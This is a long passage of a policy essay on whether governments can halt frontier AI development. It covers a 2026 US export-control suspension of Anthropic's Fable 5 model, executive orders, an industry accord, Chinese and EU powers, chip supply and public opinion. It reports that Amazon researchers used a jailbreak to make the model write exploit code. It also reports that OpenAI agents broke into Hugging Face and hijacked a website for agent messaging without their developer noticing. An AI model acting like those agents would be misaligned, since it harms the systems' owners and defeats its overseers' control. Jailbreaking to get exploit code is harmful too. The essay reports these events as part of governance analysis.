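A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not count as receiving an export. For it to count under the regulations, the company must "release" technology or source code to a foreigner. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote use by foreigners. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did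 not clearly cover such use.

Commerce could argue that access to a model is nearly as good as having it, because foreign laboratories can train their own models on its replies (distillation). Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese companies doing this. Harvard Law Review disagrees, because the mere possibility of extraction has not been enough to make something an export before. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But Commerce named the two models in its letter and did not specify any dangerous answers.

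A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court had much less reason to decide the question.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. The government acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He described the result as an operational cyber weapon.

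Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. It reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and the government has published no evidence against it.

The suspension ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government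 earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a large amount of computing power for government research. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a letter in which Lutnick said the company had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for later models.

The government used a letter of doubtful legal authority to get one of the world's most capable models switched off for 19 days and to win concessions that no statute required. Anthropic obeyed but called the order a misunderstanding. Eleven days earlier, it had applied to sell shares to the public, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, so fighting the government would have been very expensive. But the order did not cover training. Anthropic kept the weights, continued to sell its older models and used the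 time to improve the safeguards.

The Commerce Department has since returned to controlling chips, which are easier to police. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new chip rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI in general, not ASI as defined here. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets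 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule can even apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the owner needs permission before starting to use them for such customers. This avoids the weakness of the Fable letter, because the licence attaches to a chip that did leave the United States. In the same rule, BIS formally deleted the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created and its successor had never enforced. That category was the export control best suited to models, but the government had tried to control two models without it five months earlier.

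### When the state wanted access

Ten days before the Fable letter, Trump had signed an executive order that appeared to rule out anything like it. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to trusted partners, whom officials may help choose. Most news reports instead described the period as 30 days before public release.

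Earlier drafts of the scheme were stricter. An early version would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one allowed the government 90 days. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that companies wanted 14 days and that Sacks called the president to warn that the measure would slow the United States in its race with China. Trump called off the signing in May and signed the weaker version on 2 June. The administration completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what a developer agrees to when it volunteers.

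Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This limits only what officials may do under the order. The order did not change the export laws, which Commerce used against Anthropic within two weeks. WKNO's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) observes that binding regulation would have to come from Congress. But a company that had just seen a competitor lose its best product might not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

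In late June the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said the process should not become the long-term default, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The government needed no legal authority to make the request. OpenAI did support some regulation, and had called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models on the day Trump signed his executive order. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that such testing would also favour large companies over cheaper Chinese competitors.

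The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use of Anthropic's model, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Just Security dates the label to February, and Ghaffary and Eastland date it to March. The Pentagon did almost exactly what LawAI had called novel and aggressive, but to remove a developer's restrictions rather than to add safety terms.

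Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), although the wider litigation was still going on in the summer. The court thus gave Anthropic some protection against political pressure within months. The same protection would be available to a developer that wanted to resist a halt.

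The dispute also affected the Fable suspension, though the public record doesn't show whether security or resentment mattered more. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the administration could use a government role in model releases against companies it was in conflict with. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The suspension gave companies good reason to ask for that protection before accepting such a power.

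### Pauses the companies chose

Developers can stop their own work without a law or a court order, and in 2026 both leading American laboratories partly did so. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave selected companies access so they could repair their software first. In the month before launching Fable 5, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards, and by June it considered a model of the same class safe enough for general use. Release was delayed by about two months, but Anthropic kept developing its models throughout.

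After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training, and in August it said it would slow frontier development. No American government order in 2026 is known to have restrained a developer's training as much. OpenAI still released new flagship models in September and November.

A company can stop a training run within minutes because it owns the computers and its engineers know which run is dangerous. It can restart the run just as easily, and nobody outside the company can make a voluntary pause last. A company that stops alone also falls behind its rivals, just as a state does.

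Developers could agree with one another to stop, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk prosecution under antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets a president approve voluntary agreements between companies for the national defence, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. LawAI mentions agreements to pause larger training runs, or set a pace for them, as a possible use. If the act is in force, a president could therefore help willing companies arrange a slowdown without a new law from Congress.

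### What China can stop

China's government has more ways to influence its companies, and courts are less able to stop it. Since August 2023, national rules have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. Those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, who can refuse or delay approval. The Communist Party also has committees inside large private companies, and state bodies hold small "golden shares" in some of them. One bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021 and received a seat on its board.

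The Chinese government has used its wider powers over technology companies abruptly. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares two days before what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it listed in New York against their wishes, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. In the same period, they banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and approved no new video games for about nine months. These measures ended entire businesses, and the owners had little hope that a court would intervene.

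Those cases concerned finance, data, education and entertainment. Beijing has not, in any publicly known case, stopped a Chinese company from training a more capable model. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so, much like the American measures of 2026, they formally restrict the use of models but not their development. That exemption would be little obstacle if the leadership wanted to stop training. It could informally tell the few companies with enough chips to stop, and several of them need state approval for almost everything else they do.

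Open weights are the exception, because officials can remove a published model from Chinese websites but cannot recall the copies held abroad.

### States without a leading developer

The European Union has the strongest formal powers of any government that hosts no frontier developer. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe.

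The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion would pay at most €1.2 billion. A company that expects AGI to be worth trillions might pay the fine and carry on, but losing a market of some 450 million people would hurt it more. The Commission must follow a procedure in which the company can defend itself, so it will act more slowly than the Commerce Department did with its letter. Developers of models that were already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

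These powers work only on companies that want to sell in Europe. A California laboratory that trained an AGI and used it only for its own research would break no European rule on market access. Even if the Commission kept an AGI off the European market, Europeans would still be exposed to whatever it did elsewhere.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea can act earlier, by restricting the supply of chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI processors, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory they use. Any one of these governments could disrupt AI development everywhere by refusing export licences. The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, under heavy American pressure.

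Cutting off a developer's chip supply takes effect slowly. If a developer normally doubles its stock of chips every year and deliveries stop completely, after one year it will have half the chips it expected, and after two years a quarter. It can still train with all the chips it already has. Cutting off the supply of ASML's machines would take even longer to have an effect, because existing factories would continue to produce chips.

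None of the three can freely use its position against the United States. ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington a say in where they go, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. All three can easily join an American restriction, but if one of them tried to halt American laboratories on its own, it would risk its security for a delay of perhaps a year or two, and all three would lose a large part of their export income.

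Most countries have neither a leading developer nor an essential supplier. On 12 June their citizens lost access to Fable 5 because of a letter from a US government department to an American company, and no foreign government took part in the decision. These countries can still regulate what happens on their own territory. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks while it made changes to satisfy the regulator. Such restrictions protect a country's own users but would hardly slow development.

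Data centres give governments a little more leverage. Developers need land, electricity and permits, and some of the countries that supply them have begun to ask for information about the data centres. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power consumption. With this information, a host country could close an existing data centre or refuse to connect a new one to the grid. Malaysia's freedom to act is also limited. Under the November rule, advanced chips for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need an American licence unless they are going to American companies that meet reporting requirements. A developer evicted from Malaysia could also move its next project to another country that wanted the investment.

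### Who can stop whom

The American government can stop companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, so the claim that "states cannot stop private developers" is false if it refers to a developer's own government. American officials disabled a flagship product in one evening, using a law that may not apply to it. China could probably do the same to any of its developers, and could extend the order to training.

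No state can stop AGI development abroad on its own. It cannot order a laboratory under another great power's protection to stop training, and restrictions on chips or markets only make the work slower or less profitable. A state acting alone also cannot stop the development of a model whose weights are already public, even within its own borders.

Congress could ban large training runs inside the United States outright, but so far it has not done so. To order a stop without Congress, a president would have to stretch a statute written for another purpose, and a judge could overturn the order within weeks. The president could also make training harder by keeping foreign researchers away from the weights or by diverting chips, and could pressure companies that want his goodwill.

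## Why governments seldom use the powers they have

In an essay for Just Security, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman described a "tragedy of AI governance" in which those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. He thought most states worried more about regulating too much than too little, because strict rules might drive developers abroad. He pointed out that no major jurisdiction had banned research on general AI, and as of December 2026 none is known to have done so.

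Fear of losing developers explains why a small state is cautious better than it explains why the United States is. OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily leave the United States, because most of their staff and investors are there and Washington controls exports of the chips they need. The American government holds back for other reasons. It relies on the money AI companies invest, it knows less about their models than they do, and they spend heavily to influence it. Many of its officials also believe that the danger is small, or that losing to China would be worse.

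### An economy that relies on AI

President Trump sees the AI industry as an engine of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He has good reason to. In September 2025, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan attributed 75% of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT to AI-related shares. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone planned to invest roughly $500 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips. That equals about 1.6% of American GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad.

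The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. These figures overstate the country's dependence on AI, because the category includes ordinary business software and much of the equipment was imported. Furman also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have helped other industries make up perhaps half of the difference.

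A president who halted AI development would take a large political risk. Suppose AI-related shares make up 40% of the stock market's value and lose half of it after a ban on large training runs. The market then falls by 20%, and pension savings fall with it. Voters would see that loss within days and blame the president, but nobody could show them a disaster that the ban had prevented.

Economic dependence is a much weaker reason to reject lighter rules, such as requiring developers to report incidents or admit outside auditors, because complying would cost a developer very little compared with its data centres. Dependence also doesn't always stop the government from acting against a single product, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed.

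The government also needs the companies' computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) examines about 500 large computing clusters and finds that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The data cover only a minority of the world's capacity, but the trend is very large. A government that wants AI for its army and laboratories must get most of it from firms it might later need to restrain.

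### What developers learn first

Most of the people who could check a developer's claims work for developers. In the Just Security essay, Chesterman reports that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 20% to around 70% in the two decades before he wrote. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

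In 2026 governments repeatedly relied on companies to tell them what had gone wrong. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach almost three months late. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet while executives dealt with the attack on Hugging Face.

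The US government has begun to respond. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

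Such a system can only pass on what a company has noticed. OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack until after Hugging Face disclosed it. June's voluntary testing scheme would probably have missed the problem too, because it covers models that a developer is about to share, not internal research models like the one behind most of the attack.

Governments can still learn a good deal from their own tests. The National Security Agency has its classified test of hacking ability, and Britain's AI Security Institute found dangerous behaviour in two companies' models. But testers need computing power as well as skill, and some of the computing power the US government will use for its research is a gift from Anthropic, one of the companies being tested.

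Officials who lack information can act rashly as well as fail to act. Before Commerce suspended Fable, independent tests could have established whether the jailbreak in Amazon's report gave attackers anything new. Without such tests, a cautious official will usually wait, and the companies will know more than the government by the time it acts.

### Lobbying and access

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, according to federal disclosures. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million, though this covered many subjects besides AI. That is about one five-thousandth of what Meta planned to invest in 2026, so lobbying would pay for itself if it made a costly rule slightly less likely.

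Campaign contributions are larger and go to both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

These sums show effort but don't prove that it succeeded. In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had promised to regulate AI. There is clearer evidence that access to the president has had an effect, since his June order became weaker after David Sacks called him to object.

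Sometimes the president has lobbied the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a security scandal and got his job back 11 days later, after Trump had pressed the company's board directly. A president who cares this much about who runs a company needs little persuading from lobbyists that its success matters.

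### The calls for pacing and the president's refusal

Company lobbying does not fully explain why the government has not acted, because several companies themselves asked for restraint in 2026. In July, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and stresses that they wanted a means of slowing down later, not an immediate slowdown.

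The attack on Hugging Face shook Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had long favoured fast development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to "harden".

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

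1. Independent evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's.
2. Frontier developers in the United States and other democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits.
3. Governments cooperate internationally, eventually including China.

His two main reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He did not ask anyone to stop training. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

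Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each side thus saw a slowdown mainly as an advantage for the other.

The refusal suggests that belief matters independently of lobbying, because the heads of four leading developers had supported what Trump turned down. Pete Hegseth's judgement that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment also supports this. But a president whose popularity depends on share prices also has a motive for believing that the race must go on, and we cannot separate the belief from the motive using public statements. The executives also risked little by giving their support, since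 three of Amodei's rivals could praise a general slowdown without committing themselves to any particular one.

### What the six companies promised

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The table lists its four promises and the dates that officials and companies agreed to on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

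| Each company will | Date |
|---|---|
| Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Set up an internal team to check that these controls work and to fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
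| Give an independent committee of its board oversight of the whole arrangement | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

None of this slows development. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. An auditor who visits and writes a report for the board also learns much less than Amodei's permanent evaluators would. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories took on no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called the promises "morally binding".

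The Accord may still have some force. Dates make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept its word. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a developer that advertised audits it never carried out. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the promises into law "over time".

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which carries its own legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A developer that fears such suits has another reason not to slow down.

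The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its four leaders have plenty in their other jobs. Jay Clayton is director of national intelligence, Andrew Ferguson heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office, and Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. At a meeting on 15 October, they adopted a charter that gave them 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. They also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

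Other parts of the administration have taken the same position. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*). On the day of the Accord, Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

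Chesterman suggested that serious regulation might have to wait for a crisis. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a small one, and the government responded with promises it could not enforce. The attack hurt hardly anyone, and perhaps a crisis changes policy only when it hurts many people.

### Whether safety rules lose the race

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) attacks the belief behind this policy, that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rival. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Many scholars have questioned whether there is a race at all, but Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first and asks whether abandoning the rules improves security.

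Abiri finds that the case for deregulating AI fails in three ways. First, a technological lead does not last, because AI spreads quickly. In his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Second, rules do not necessarily slow innovation, since companies can invest more confidently when they know what the law requires. He compares AI with the car industry, where environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. Third, deregulation makes a country less safe, because its enemies soon have the same tools without safeguards. He expects damage from disinformation and cyberattacks first, then from biological weapons, and eventually from AGI that nobody can control. When every country accepts the case for deregulation, they all become more vulnerable.

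A supporter of racing can use the shrinking gap to argue against Abiri. If the United States is only two months ahead, a rule that delays it by three months loses the lead. Abiri would answer that the lead was about to disappear anyway. His figures may also be out of date, since Alberto wrote in September 2026 that China was too far behind to threaten the Western lead. Modest rules look acceptable in either case, because the United States can accept some delay if Alberto is right and has little lead to protect if Abiri is. The exception is if officials expect a narrow lead to become permanent.

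His claim that rules need not slow innovation is harder to judge. Much of the research he cites is about environmental law, which generally had small effects on competitiveness, but AI products change much faster than cars. If the government had reviewed each of Anthropic's 12 major models of 2026 for 30 days, one at a time, the reviews would have taken 360 days. But a developer can train its next model while officials review the last one, so reviews would delay sales more than research.

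Abiri makes a strong case that audits, liability and incident reporting would not make a country lose the race. That case does not apply to a unilateral halt, which would set the country back far more than an audit and give its rival all the time it needs. But officials often argue against both on the same grounds, that China would win.

Abiri thinks the belief survives because it is useful to companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and to politicians, who want a simple story. This probably explains some of its appeal, but people can sincerely hold a convenient belief, and it might be true.

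### The case against using these powers

Some officials hold back because they think stopping AI would be a mistake. They mainly cite its benefits. Amodei, who makes the same argument, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in roughly 6 million more deaths. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, the delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.08 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% will find it easy to believe that an extra year of safety work could reduce it by that much. But someone who puts the risk near zero, or who thinks that a halt in one country would merely let another build the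 same dangerous system, will see only the 6 million deaths.

The sceptic can also point to the limited evidence of harm. Chesterman, who wants much stronger regulation, concedes that fears about AI may be exaggerated. He observes that countries negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt, whereas AI has done nothing comparable. The incidents of 2026 exposed real failures of control but caused little lasting damage. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press, but that is a personal judgement, and a government that closed an industry because of it would struggle to defend the decision in court. The 2026 incidents justify mandatory reporting and outside testing much more clearly than they justify a halt.

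Another reason is the suspicion that developers want rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares based on a claimed $30 trillion market. A slowdown tends to preserve the competitors' current ranking. Safety rules with fixed costs can also protect large firms. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends half.

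These are good reasons to examine any rule a developer proposes, and to exempt small companies that train no dangerous models. They do not show that the danger is imaginary. Many of the employees who signed the July letter presumably hold shares that would lose value in a serious slowdown. Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race for customers and investment is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry police itself, which makes him a critic of the Accord's approach as much as of Amodei.

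### What the public wants

Americans are more worried about AI than their government's policy suggests. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% said AI had been developing "too fast". The question was about speed in general, so respondents may have had many reasons for their answer, including lost jobs and electricity bills.

In an earlier poll, conducted in the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults how AI that surpasses humans should be developed. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban. The 64% includes both people who would accept such AI once it was proven safe and people who would never accept it. Only the second group clearly supports a permanent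 ban, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

Polls on superintelligence may soon become harder to interpret. On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the new usage spreads, some people asked about banning superintelligence will think the question is about chatbots. So far it has not caught on with the public. Crowell & Moring's account of the Accord mentions a poll in which 53% preferred the old term and 9% the new one.

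Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Because the poll asked about AI and data centres together, some of that 56% may care about the noise and power consumption of a data centre near their home and have no opinion on AGI.

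The new Congress could give the government powers it lacks. Members of both parties have drafted bills on safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and a compulsory "kill switch". In November Amodei added his own principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Irreplaceable, a new campaign group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants Congress to halt all frontier development while it writes the rules.

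Congress also faces obstacles to acting on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. The parties disagree about whether federal rules should replace state rules. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if they all backed a bill, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans to override him.

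## How the ability to stop AI development shrinks over time

A government that waits for a new Congress or for clearer evidence of danger assumes that it can still stop AI development later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) imagines a government that concludes further development is too dangerous, and asks which earlier events would leave it unable to stop it. Some of these events are already under way, and he thinks several would be almost impossible for a government to undo.

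### What a halt would require

Governments can't easily see what a company's researchers are working on, but they can find tens of thousands of specialised chips. Barnett therefore assumes a regime built around a compute threshold, with four main parts:

1. States ban training runs above the threshold.
2. Owners of more than a few AI chips move them into monitored data centres, where inspectors or devices check that nobody uses them for banned training.
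3. Governments track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centres.
4. Governments restrict research that would make the threshold useless, mainly research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

Rival states would also have to check one another's compliance. People could go on using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

He takes this regime from a draft treaty that he wrote with three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place outside monitored facilities. Together,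 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty's limits are strict enough that they would have banned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the training threshold low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips starts at about 750 H100s, nearly 50 times the treaty's limit on chips.

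Barnett argues that a government that only wanted to slow or steer development would need most of the same tools as one that wanted to stop it, because it would still have to know who was training what. He concedes that these tools matter much less to a government that is content with liability law or companies' own safety reports. His argument therefore concerns stopping development with high confidence that nobody is cheating, and weaker kinds of regulation could remain possible despite much of what he describes.

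### What a government could undo later

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI development and rates how easily they could reverse each one. The table gives his descriptions in shortened form.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | States stop trusting the monitoring | Existing chips, or new production, become too scattered to track | |
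| Thresholds | | Developers can train across many small sites; research limits fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without human help |
| Politics | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; deterrence is weak | Society depends on AI; power spreads among more countries | |

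Three of the four reversible failures are political. A later government can accept inspections that an earlier one refused, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded or make researchers forget an algorithm. The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he gives no probabilities.

The hardware failures have not happened yet. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and most of the chips are in the United States. But chips are spreading to smaller countries, and Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips and governments lose track of 1% of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough to train a frontier model. If the stock grows to 50 million, 250,000 would be missing even if governments halved the share they lose.

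Some chips are already missing from official records. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Governments could also make chips harder to track by stockpiling them before a ban or refusing to let anyone count those in military data centres. Barnett recommends that small users rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips, which would keep most of the hardware in large facilities that officials can find.

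On the political side, Barnett expects armies, firms and households to rely more on AI as they organise themselves around it, and investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. A halt that left existing models running would avoid much of the disruption to users, but investors would still lose money. A war between the United States and China would make restraint even harder, because it would end negotiations and give both sides a reason to hurry.

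A government could become willing to stop AI development just as it loses the ability to do so, because public opposition may grow. Barnett accepts that job losses or misuse might turn the public against further development, and in September 2026 most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast.

### Why training is easier to stop than use

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A data centre of that size can use as much electricity as a small city and needs many suppliers, so a government can find it. Once the model is trained, a cluster of a few chips that fits in an office can run it.

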